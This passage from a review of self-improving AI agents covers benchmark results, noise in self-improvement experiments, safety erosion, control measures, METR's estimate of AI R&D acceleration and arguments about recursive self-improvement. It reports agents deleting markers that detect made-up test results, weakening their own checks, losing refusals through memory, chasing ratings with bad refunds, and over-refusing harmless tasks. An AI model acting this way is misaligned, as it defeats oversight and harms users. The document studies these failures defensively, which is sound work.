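| A separate harness edited for each task | 71.8% | 85.6% |

Retries did at least as well as harness editing in both settings. Without tests, editing a shared harness lowered GPT-5.4's score from 75.3% to 69.7%, because the agent had only its own diagnosis of what had gone wrong. With tests, the best shared harness averaged 69.7% on a single attempt, only 2.1 points above the original. Most of the rise to 79.0% therefore came from making five attempts.

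Wang and colleagues then checked whether the improved harness would help on new tasks. They edited it using 45 tasks, chose the best version on 10 others and tested that version on the remaining 34. The average score was 63.2% both before and after the edits. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 stayed the same and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4. A test with 34 tasks could miss a small benefit, but doubling the budget for Opus didn't reveal one either.

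The agents made reasonable edits, including adding reminders to finish on time, shortening long outputs and blocking submissions with missing files. When they edited a harness for one task, though, they mostly wrote down facts about that task, such as which version of a program to install. A competent agent could often rediscover these facts in a single attempt. Some hard tasks stayed unsolved whatever the harness, and every added instruction took up space in the prompt.

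#### Why games were different

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of visual games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. Each level's score is the square of a ratio, the number of actions a human needs divided by the number the agent needs, with a cap slightly above 1. An agent that takes twice as many actions as a human scores 0.25.

Wang and colleagues gave agents up to 2,000 actions in each of the 25 public games. They started from VISTA, a strong harness for visual games, but turned off the memory where an agent keeps notes on how a game works. They compared this version with two others that could change during play. The table shows average scores as percentages.

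| What the agent could change during a game | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 43.3 | 21.1 |
| Its memory | 59.3 | 25.9 |
| Its memory, skills, tools and automatic rules | 77.5 | 38.2 |

The full set of changes raised the score in 19 games with Opus and 18 with GPT-5.6 Terra, so the result doesn't depend on a few games with very large gains. But turning off VISTA's memory made the starting point weaker. Compared with the normal version, with its memory on, new skills and tools added 18.2 points for Opus and 12.3 for Terra.

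Tools explain much of the difference. On average, Opus wrote about 11 tools per game and used them 132 times, while Terra wrote 20 and used them 197 times. In one game, Terra had trouble comparing symbols because it treated them as seven pixels wide when they were five. It cleared one of six levels in 1,415 actions with memory alone, but with the full harness it wrote a tool that compared the pixels and finished the game in 256 actions.

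A shell and a short prompt are already enough for most of the Terminal-Bench tasks that the model can solve. The unfamiliar games left more room for improvement, gave frequent feedback, and lasted long enough for a tool to save more work than it took to build. Wang and colleagues found smaller gains in longer strategy and simulation games, where editing the harness raised average scores from 48.3 to 54.7 for Opus and from 45.9 to 49.8 for GPT-5.4.

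In the game tests, each agent adapted its harness to the game it was playing, which is closer to learning on the job. The results don't show that agents can write one harness that is better for everything. The budgets also matched only in game actions and didn't count thinking or running analysis tools, so the better scores may have used more tokens. The newest models may have little left to gain on the public games, since VISTA's creators report perfect scores on all 25 with Claude Opus 5.

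### Gains that appear when nothing has changed

Matched budgets control for extra attempts, but noise in a self-improvement experiment can still be mistaken for learning. *Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens by giving an unchanged model the same tests as models trained on their own answers. Its loop changes a model's weights rather than its harness, but the same control works for either.

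They first gave the unchanged Qwen3-8B model 200 mathematics problems twice, using settings meant to produce the same answers each time. From the first run to the second, the model appeared to learn 6 problems and forget 9. Most of these changes came from the way the computer processed several requests at once.

Even with more attempts per problem, the unchanged model still appeared to improve. Some researchers say a model has gained a new ability if it solves a problem that the original failed on every attempt. The unchanged model failed 25 competition problems on all 128 attempts, then solved 7 of them at least once when given another 128 attempts each. This measure would count those 7 problems (28%) as new abilities, even though the model had learned nothing.

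Requiring two correct answers excluded all seven successes, because each had happened only once. But the stricter rule still produced false gains on 5.8% of the problems when Xu and colleagues compared all 11 of their evaluations of the unchanged model with one another. They recommend pooling all the evaluations of the original model and testing each problem's change against the pooled results.

With this method, three forms of self-training improved at most 2 of the 22 problems that the original model almost never solved, while training on a stronger model's answers improved 8 to 11. Self-training also made the model lose 88 to 106 of the 1,163 problems chosen to be neither very easy nor very hard. The unchanged model appeared to lose about 8.

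Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, found similar problems in agents that browse the web and write themselves lessons after each task. They tested two published memory systems with GPT-5 mini, running each experiment three times. Adding memory made results vary more between runs in 17 of 24 comparisons. On one set of 180 tasks, the gap between the best and worst runs was 4.4 points without memory and 7.8 points with one of the systems. A chance difference early in a run can change the first lessons, which then affect every later task.

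The order of the tasks mattered even more. The benchmark usually starts with easier tasks, and in that order the better of the two memory systems raised the average score by 1.5 points, which could be due to chance. When Ye and colleagues shuffled the tasks, the same system lowered the score by 4.5 points. Real users don't sort their requests by difficulty, so the shuffled result is more realistic.

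Many of the harmful lessons sounded sensible. The agents often advised themselves to use a website's programming interface, although they could only click and type in a browser. The part of the system that wrote the lessons had no information about this limit. Adding that information, along with feedback and grading criteria, recovered 31% of the loss. *Phantom Guardrails* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a related error in which a harness-editing loop adds a rule to protect against a failure that never happened, and the rule appears to work because the failure never occurs.

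A self-improvement experiment should run an unchanged agent through the same tests and also repeat the whole loop, with tasks in a different order each time. Rerunning only the final agent doesn't show how much luck went into producing it.

### A better agent or a better improver

Loops like these have clearly produced agents that do their tasks better, at least when the starting harness was holding the model back. Recursive improvement also requires the agent to become better at making improvements. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of robots and other agents that act in an environment, gives a test for this. The changed improvement process must produce a better next change than the original process would have.

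The version of the DGM in which the starting agent wrote every edit comes close to that test. It scored about 10 points lower on both benchmarks than the full DGM, in which the improved agents edited themselves. About 51% of the new agents in the full DGM could still edit code, compared with 33% when the starting agent wrote the edits. This is reasonable evidence that the agents became better at carrying out changes to themselves.

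It doesn't show that the agents became better at deciding what to change. In both versions, o1 wrote the feature requests, with the same instructions throughout, and the agents couldn't alter the rules for choosing parents. A tool that edits a few lines without replacing the whole file is enough to explain much of the advantage. *Hyperagents* (2026) extends the DGM to let the agent also edit the procedure it uses to propose changes.

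There is also little sign that each improvement makes the next one larger. In the ELITE run described earlier, the first accepted update raised the Pro score by 21.7 points, and the next four together added 5.0. This looks more like a loop running out of easy improvements than one speeding up, though it doesn't prove there is a limit, because the score was approaching its maximum by then.

The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) finds that some systems have improved the way they produce changes, in limited settings, but that none has shown reliably accelerating improvement. A second survey with the same main title (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) finds that nearly all of the 1,250 papers it covers study improvement measured by a fixed outside evaluator, and that very few let a system change its own definition of "better".

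A more direct experiment would separate the two abilities. Researchers could take the starting and final agents from a self-modifying loop and ask each to improve a copy of the same third agent, with the same model, budget and number of edits. They would repeat this several times and compare the resulting agents on held-out tasks. If the copies edited by the final agent did better, the final agent would have become better at improving agents. To find out whether progress was accelerating, researchers would need to repeat the comparison over several generations and see whether the advantage kept growing.

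## Risks of unsupervised self-modification and how to limit them

An agent that rewrites itself can do better on its benchmark while getting worse in ways the benchmark doesn't measure. It may start helping with requests it used to refuse, or reuse a tool that has a security hole. A set of programming tasks won't reveal either problem. This can happen even if nobody attacks the agent or trains it to misbehave.

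### How a self-modifying agent goes wrong

The simplest cause is that the acceptance rule ignores whatever the score leaves out. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarizes the problem as "safety is costly, and evolution optimizes costs away". For example, if an agent asks for confirmation before it deletes files, but the benchmark counts only finished tasks, a version that skips the question finishes sooner and is accepted.

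Small losses also add up. The same survey calculates that an agent losing 1% of its safe behaviour with each version would lose about 40% over 50 versions. This figure is calculated rather than measured, but it shows why comparing each version only with the previous one is risky. Suppose the first version refuses 90 of 100 harmful test requests. The refusal rate would fall by less than a point per version, while chance alone typically moves the difference between two runs by about 4 points, so a test could easily miss the loss. After 20 versions the refusal rate would be about 74%, and a comparison with the first version would probably reveal the drop.

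A single bad change can do as much harm if later versions inherit it. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren et al., 2025) describes an agent that wrote a tool for finding personal details, such as names and phone numbers, in customer data. The tool worked well enough on that task, but the agent later reused it on medical records and left in ages and postal codes, which can identify a patient.

An agent can also weaken its own limits. A harness often contains time limits, permission checks and logging alongside the agent's tools, and removing a check that slows the agent down may raise its score. Versions of the Darwin Gödel Machine deleted the markers that researchers used to detect made-up test results. This can happen whenever the loop rewards the result, even if the agent has no aim of escaping supervision.

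Finally, people may stop understanding the system. After the agent has made dozens of changes, nobody may know why a piece of code exists or whether it is safe to remove. Checking the model won't help if its weights never changed. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) argues that frozen weights are not enough to show that a self-modifying system's capabilities will level off, because the tools and code around the model can keep expanding them.

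### Agents that became less safe as they learned

Shao and colleagues measured agents' safety before and after the agents changed their memory, workflow, tools or weights. In one experiment, a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through SWE-bench Verified three times and wrote down strategies from its attempts. The researchers then asked it to write harmful code, with and without those strategies in its prompt. In another experiment, the search method AFlow ran for 20 rounds to find a better way to organise calls to a model on programming problems.

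| What changed | Measure | Before | After | After a countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent's memory | Harmful requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Coding agent's memory | Harmful requests carried out | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Harmful requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Harmful requests carried out | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |
| Memory of past customer cases | Unsafe responses | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |

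The countermeasures were short instructions. The agents with memory were instructed to treat past experience as reference material and decide independently, and the workflow was instructed to pay attention to safety when combining answers. None of the countermeasures recovered half of the loss.

The best workflow looked harmless because it asked the model for three separate solutions and combined them, a sensible way to solve programming problems. But three attempts give the model three chances to comply with a harmful request. If the model refused on each attempt 36.3% of the time, independently of the others, it would refuse on all three only 4.8% of the time, close to the workflow's measured rate of 5.6%. Attempts at the same request are rarely independent, so this may not be the whole explanation. Shao and colleagues also found that the combining step could favor a more detailed solution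 that did more harm.

The researchers wrote 40 customer cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history in which some action had earned good feedback. In one, a medical agent whose memories favoured reassurance told a user who had been shot to take deep breaths. Because the researchers wrote the histories themselves, the 71.8% figure shows how badly models handle misleading memories but is weak evidence of how often such memories arise.

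In a longer simulation, a customer-service agent built up its own memory over 100 rounds. Its behaviour on ten test questions stayed stable until about round 60 and then suddenly got much worse. According to the logs, shortly before the drop it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds earn high ratings. Sudden drops are therefore worth watching for as well as gradual decline.

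Training on self-generated data can gradually make models less safe. Shao and colleagues had small Qwen models invent programming problems and learn from solving them, and tested the models' safety every ten steps. The share of safe responses fell gradually over 200 steps, although the training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. For one model, extra safety training afterwards raised the share only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level. An agent trained to operate a computer lost its ability to refuse harmful instructions and began clicking on phishing sites it had previously avoided.

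To test the risks of reusing tools, the researchers gave agents 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless but invited the agent to build a tool, and the second made a security flaw in that tool matter. Across eight models, agents handled the second task unsafely 65.5% of the time on average. The experiment did not compare them with agents that wrote new code for the second task, so reuse may not have caused all these failures. When agents considered adopting outside projects with hidden malicious code, the most cautious of six models refused only 7.28% of them. Telling that model to assess safety first raised the figure to 69.0%, by far the largest improvement from any of the countermeasures, but the model still accepted nearly a third of them.

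#### The effect of harmless experience

In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether memories of harmless tasks also make agents less safe. Seven models completed ordinary web or household tasks, stored what they had learned, and then received harmful tasks. Their weights never changed. The table shows how often four of the models carried out the harmful tasks.

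| Model | Browser tasks, before | Browser tasks, after | Household tasks, before | Household tasks, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.0% | 50.0% | 21.2% | 29.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.0% | 23.0% | 30.1% | 39.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.0% | 61.0% | 24.5% | 36.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.0% | 53.0% | 25.3% | 28.6% |

Some of these increases, taken individually, could be due to chance, but the rate rose for all seven models on all three benchmarks. The newest models tested date from late 2025, so the exact rates may differ for current models.

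When the researchers replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length, Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out 17% of the harmful browser tasks, the same as before it had any memories, so longer prompts did not cause the drop in safety. Retrieving more memories per task made GPT-4o less safe. The memories were nearly all about how to get something done, with almost none about when to stop.

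Part of the decline occurs because the agents become more capable. In 18% to 39% of the household cases where an agent went from safe to unsafe, depending on the model, the memories had mainly fixed the format of its output. The agent had previously been harmless because it couldn't complete the task. Any loop that makes agents more capable will have this effect, so a starting version may have a good safety record partly because it fails at some tasks.

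In a further test, Zhao and colleagues added memories of refusing harmful tasks. These largely prevented the decline in safety, but GPT-4o then completed fewer harmless tasks. A safety test should therefore include harmless requests too, or the loop may accept an agent that refuses too much. *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (2026) found that agents also lost skills they had mastered when they changed their workflows, tools, weights or memories to suit new tasks.

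### Limits to set before the run

The most effective limits are easiest to set before the loop starts. No experiment has tested the steps below as a complete procedure, but each addresses a failure that researchers have observed.

The first safeguard is to limit what the agent may change. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026), a proposal without experiments, ranks changes to an agent from lowest to highest risk: changes to a single answer, memory, skills, prompts and planning rules, model weights, and the procedure that produces improvements. It rates memory as low to moderate risk, which looks too low given that a coding agent's refusals fell by 45 points through memory alone. A short list of editable parts is easy to enforce, but the loop can't find improvements outside it, and changes to a permitted part can still cause harm.

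The next step is to isolate the agent by giving it a copy of the data, no real credentials and access only to approved network addresses. This keeps failed experiments from doing damage outside the copy. The drawbacks are that the agent can't learn from live systems and someone has to maintain a realistic copy. Isolation also doesn't reveal flaws that matter only after deployment, such as a tool that is safe in the test environment but leaks data in the real one.

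The evaluator, permission settings, spending limit and activity recorder should run under an account the agent can't use. Huxiu's *当AI开始自己造自己* (2026) ("When AI starts building itself"), an opinion piece on regulation, recommends dividing the stages of improvement so that no single system controls the whole loop. These protections take extra engineering, and a person has to make any legitimate change to the protected parts. Even a perfectly protected evaluator only measures what its designer included, so a search can find a less safe workflow without tampering with anything, as AFlow's did.

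### Checks on every accepted version

Developers should then rerun the same safety tests on each accepted version, using both harmful requests and harmless ones that an overcautious agent might refuse. They should compare the results with those of the original version as well as the previous one. Testing only accepted versions limits the number of test runs.

A larger test can catch rarer failures. If an agent passes all 300 requests, its true failure rate is probably below 1%. But the same test has a 74% chance of missing a failure that happens once in a thousand requests, which may be common enough to matter in a popular product. As with other test items, the proposer shouldn't see these requests, and a separate set must be reserved for the final audit.

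Some changes also need a person's approval, whatever their scores. Sensible categories include new network access or credentials, tools that can delete, pay or publish, outside code, and anything that affects limits or logging. The loop has to wait for each decision, so broad categories can remove most of the benefit of running overnight, while narrow ones let more changes through without review. Memory is easy to overlook because it grows during normal work, without anyone submitting a change. One option is to let the agent collect memories during a run and have a person approve them in batches before the next version can use them.

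*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s that modified its own problem-solving rules, relied heavily on its user to interpret the results and remove unproductive rules. Human approval adds little protection if the reviewer can't understand the change. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) compares this with a judge deciding on bail, who may hardly ever overrule an opaque AI that labels someone "high-risk". A reviewer would probably have approved AFlow's three attempts too, so approval can't replace the safety tests.

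### Undoing a bad change and stopping in time

Besides the usual record of each attempt, the loop should store every accepted version's memory and tools, its safety results and who approved it. Because the record shows each version's parent, a team that finds a bad change can list every version that inherited it. Storage costs little, but reading the records takes time, so a fault that nobody suspects may go unnoticed. In the refund simulation, the logs let the researchers trace a sudden collapse to one event, which they could not have done from scores alone.

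Restoring the old code may not be enough. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), another survey, points out that controls that block an action usually don't remove the memory or workflow that led to it, so the agent may try again. A saved version should therefore include the code, memory, tools and the exact model the agent used. Rehearsing the rollback means restoring an earlier version in full, running its tests and checking that the results match the originals apart from noise. This takes one round of tests and some downtime.

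A rollback also discards good work. If version 5 introduced a fault and the loop is now at version 20, going back to version 4 undoes 16 changes. Some of the harmless ones may have depended on version 5, so each one worth keeping needs testing again. A rollback can't reverse anything the agent has already done outside the system, which is another reason to isolate the agent.

The final safeguard is a set of hard limits on money, time and accepted changes, enforced by a program outside the agent. A limit on accepted changes is useful because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing a problem. If each version lost 1% of its safe behaviour, a mandatory review after ten versions would limit the loss to about 10% before a person checked. The loop should also stop if a safety test falls below a level fixed in advance, or if the agent tries to reach something outside its permissions. These limits will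 sometimes stop a run that was about to succeed. They also miss harm that takes almost no time or money, such as deleting a database with a single command.

### Loops that build the next model

AI companies are running a much larger loop, in which models help to build their successors. Scribner (2026) reports in *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* that, according to an OpenAI employee, the company has largely automated the training of experimental models, with AI systems running experiments under human direction. Many people call the expected end point recursive self-improvement, but they disagree about when the term applies. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) separates getting better at one task, improving a system permanently, and improving the process that produces improvements. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that recursive improvement doesn't require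 one AI to rewrite itself, because people and several AI systems could share the work. It adds that AI's larger role in research doesn't by itself show that each improvement leads to further ones.

The most detailed evidence on whether this is happening is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. It concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

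The figure depends on how METR analysed the data:

| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main benchmark analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Overall range that would not surprise METR | 1.3 to 3 times |

METR's rough guess is that AI accounts for 80% of the current acceleration, not 80% of the progress. If Anthropic's pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI would contribute about 38% of the current pace. Without AI, Anthropic would still be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace.

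Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

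A change in training could also explain why Anthropic's progress sped up in late 2025. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist observes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short comments begun in 2024, that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024. Coding agents were then too weak to be the cause, and the change coincided with the introduction of reasoning models. Anthropic's later speed-up was of similar size, so it may simply have adopted large-scale reasoning training later. METR also thinks factors other than AI probably influenced the late 2025 speed-up. A single change in training should produce one jump to a new steady pace, whereas AI that keeps improving AI research should make the pace continue to rise.

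Progress can speed up while the catastrophic risk from the models is still low. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

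#### Doubts about the idea

Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, argues that such evidence covers too narrow a range of abilities. Benchmarks tend to use problems whose answers a computer can check, and developers train models on the same kind of problem. Progress on these problems may not extend to choosing research questions or abandoning a bad idea, which is where agents failed when Kirgis and colleagues gave them open-ended projects. Salvaggio also questions what the "self" is in self-improvement. Many copies of one model share the same training, so without new input they may converge on the same ideas.

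This is a good argument against expecting a fully automated loop to take off soon. It is a weaker argument against METR's measurements, because people at Anthropic still choose directions and supply new ideas. Wen makes the same distinction in a survey, and takes the sceptical position seriously, partly because formal results suggest that training without an outside signal makes models worse. But those results don't limit how much companies can gain by combining modest self-improvement with human direction.

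### Where to draw the line

Conitzer's objection is more basic. In October 2026, at an event held by the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, he joined a working group that tried to list the conditions under which starting recursive self-improvement would make sense. Suggestions ranged from fixing security holes to making sure the resulting AI wouldn't take over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer thinks the members disagreed because they were imagining different outcomes.

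At the first of three levels, the result is a far more capable version of today's AI that still acts mostly through computers. At the second, AI acts independently in the physical world, for example by running robot factories, but people can still follow its reasoning. At the third, people can't follow its reasoning, so they couldn't give useful feedback even if it asked. Conitzer knows of no good way to predict which level to expect, and wants more clarity before anyone starts. Better cybersecurity would help at the first level but wouldn't be enough at the third. He also thinks handing alignment research to AI doesn't solve the problem, because people's last chance to get alignment right would be when they create the AI that does the research.

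Companies may start anyway because they expect their rivals to. Conitzer models this as a game in which the side that starts gains a benefit of 1 but causes an expected harm of *r* to both sides. The table shows the result for one side.

| Who starts | Harms add up, *r* = 0.75 | Second start adds no harm, *r* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Only this side | 0.25 | −0.5 |
| Only the other side | −0.75 | −1.5 |
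| Neither | 0 | 0 |

The first game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by starting, whatever the other does, but if both start, both end up worse off than if neither had. In this version the dilemma exists only when *r* is between 0.5 and 1. Above 1, starting hurts even the side that does it. In the second game, starting makes sense only if the other side starts. An agreement to hold back would then be stable as long as each side could trust the other, whereas in the first game it would also need a penalty for breaking it. Outside assessments could help build that trust, but heavy redactions make them less useful for this.

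Any agreement also needs a definition of starting. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, run by a US nonprofit, is working with developers and researchers on guidance for managing the risk. The Institute for Security and Technology says there are no agreed signals for when self-improvement should trigger closer monitoring. Jackson, in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, takes up how to distinguish it from routine AI development and which set-ups need stronger safeguards. Huxiu's article offers a concrete scheme:

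| What the AI does | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Ordinary research assistance | No extra limits |
| Automatic optimisation towards a fixed goal | Isolation and stored logs |
| Forms its own hypotheses and changes a system's structure | Limited resources and compulsory outside tests |
| Does most of the research and development | Special licence and continuous audits |
| Full recursive self-improvement | No unsupervised development, and international evaluation of any experiment |

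The categories would be hard to apply. Autoresearch has a fixed goal but also forms hypotheses and changes a model's structure, so someone running it on one GPU at home could need outside tests. The scheme's separate control on computing resources could exempt such small projects. At the other end of the scale, a regulator would have to determine whether AI does most of a company's research, and METR's estimate of AI's contribution was still very uncertain after eleven weeks inside Anthropic.

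### What small loops can tell us about large ones

Safe behaviour can erode in the same way in a loop of any size. A company that chooses training methods by their scores in coding and mathematics can lose whatever those scores don't measure, as AFlow did. For the same reason, keeping an evaluator outside the system's control is useful in loops of any size.

The measured rates don't carry over to other systems, because most come from models released in 2025, working with simple harnesses and without the safety training that a company can add before release. The self-training experiments are the closest match because they changed the weights, but they used models far smaller than a leading company's. Their main lesson is that training on harmless data can make a model less safe, and that further training may not fully restore its safety.

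Small loops are also a poor guide to how far a large one can go. An agent that edits its harness around a fixed model often runs out of easy improvements, as in Ren and colleagues' ELITE experiments. *Audit the Scaffold* argues that a self-modifying system avoids this only if the range of changes it can reach keeps growing, and a new model may extend that range in a way a new prompt can't. So the trend in a harness's score doesn't show whether a company's loop will slow down or speed up.

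A harness can change every few minutes, while a new model takes much longer to train, which leaves people time to test it. Harness changes are usually easier to reverse, though, as Ren and colleagues note in their survey. A company can restore a model's old weights, but by the time it discovers a fault, the new model may already have written code and training data for its successor.
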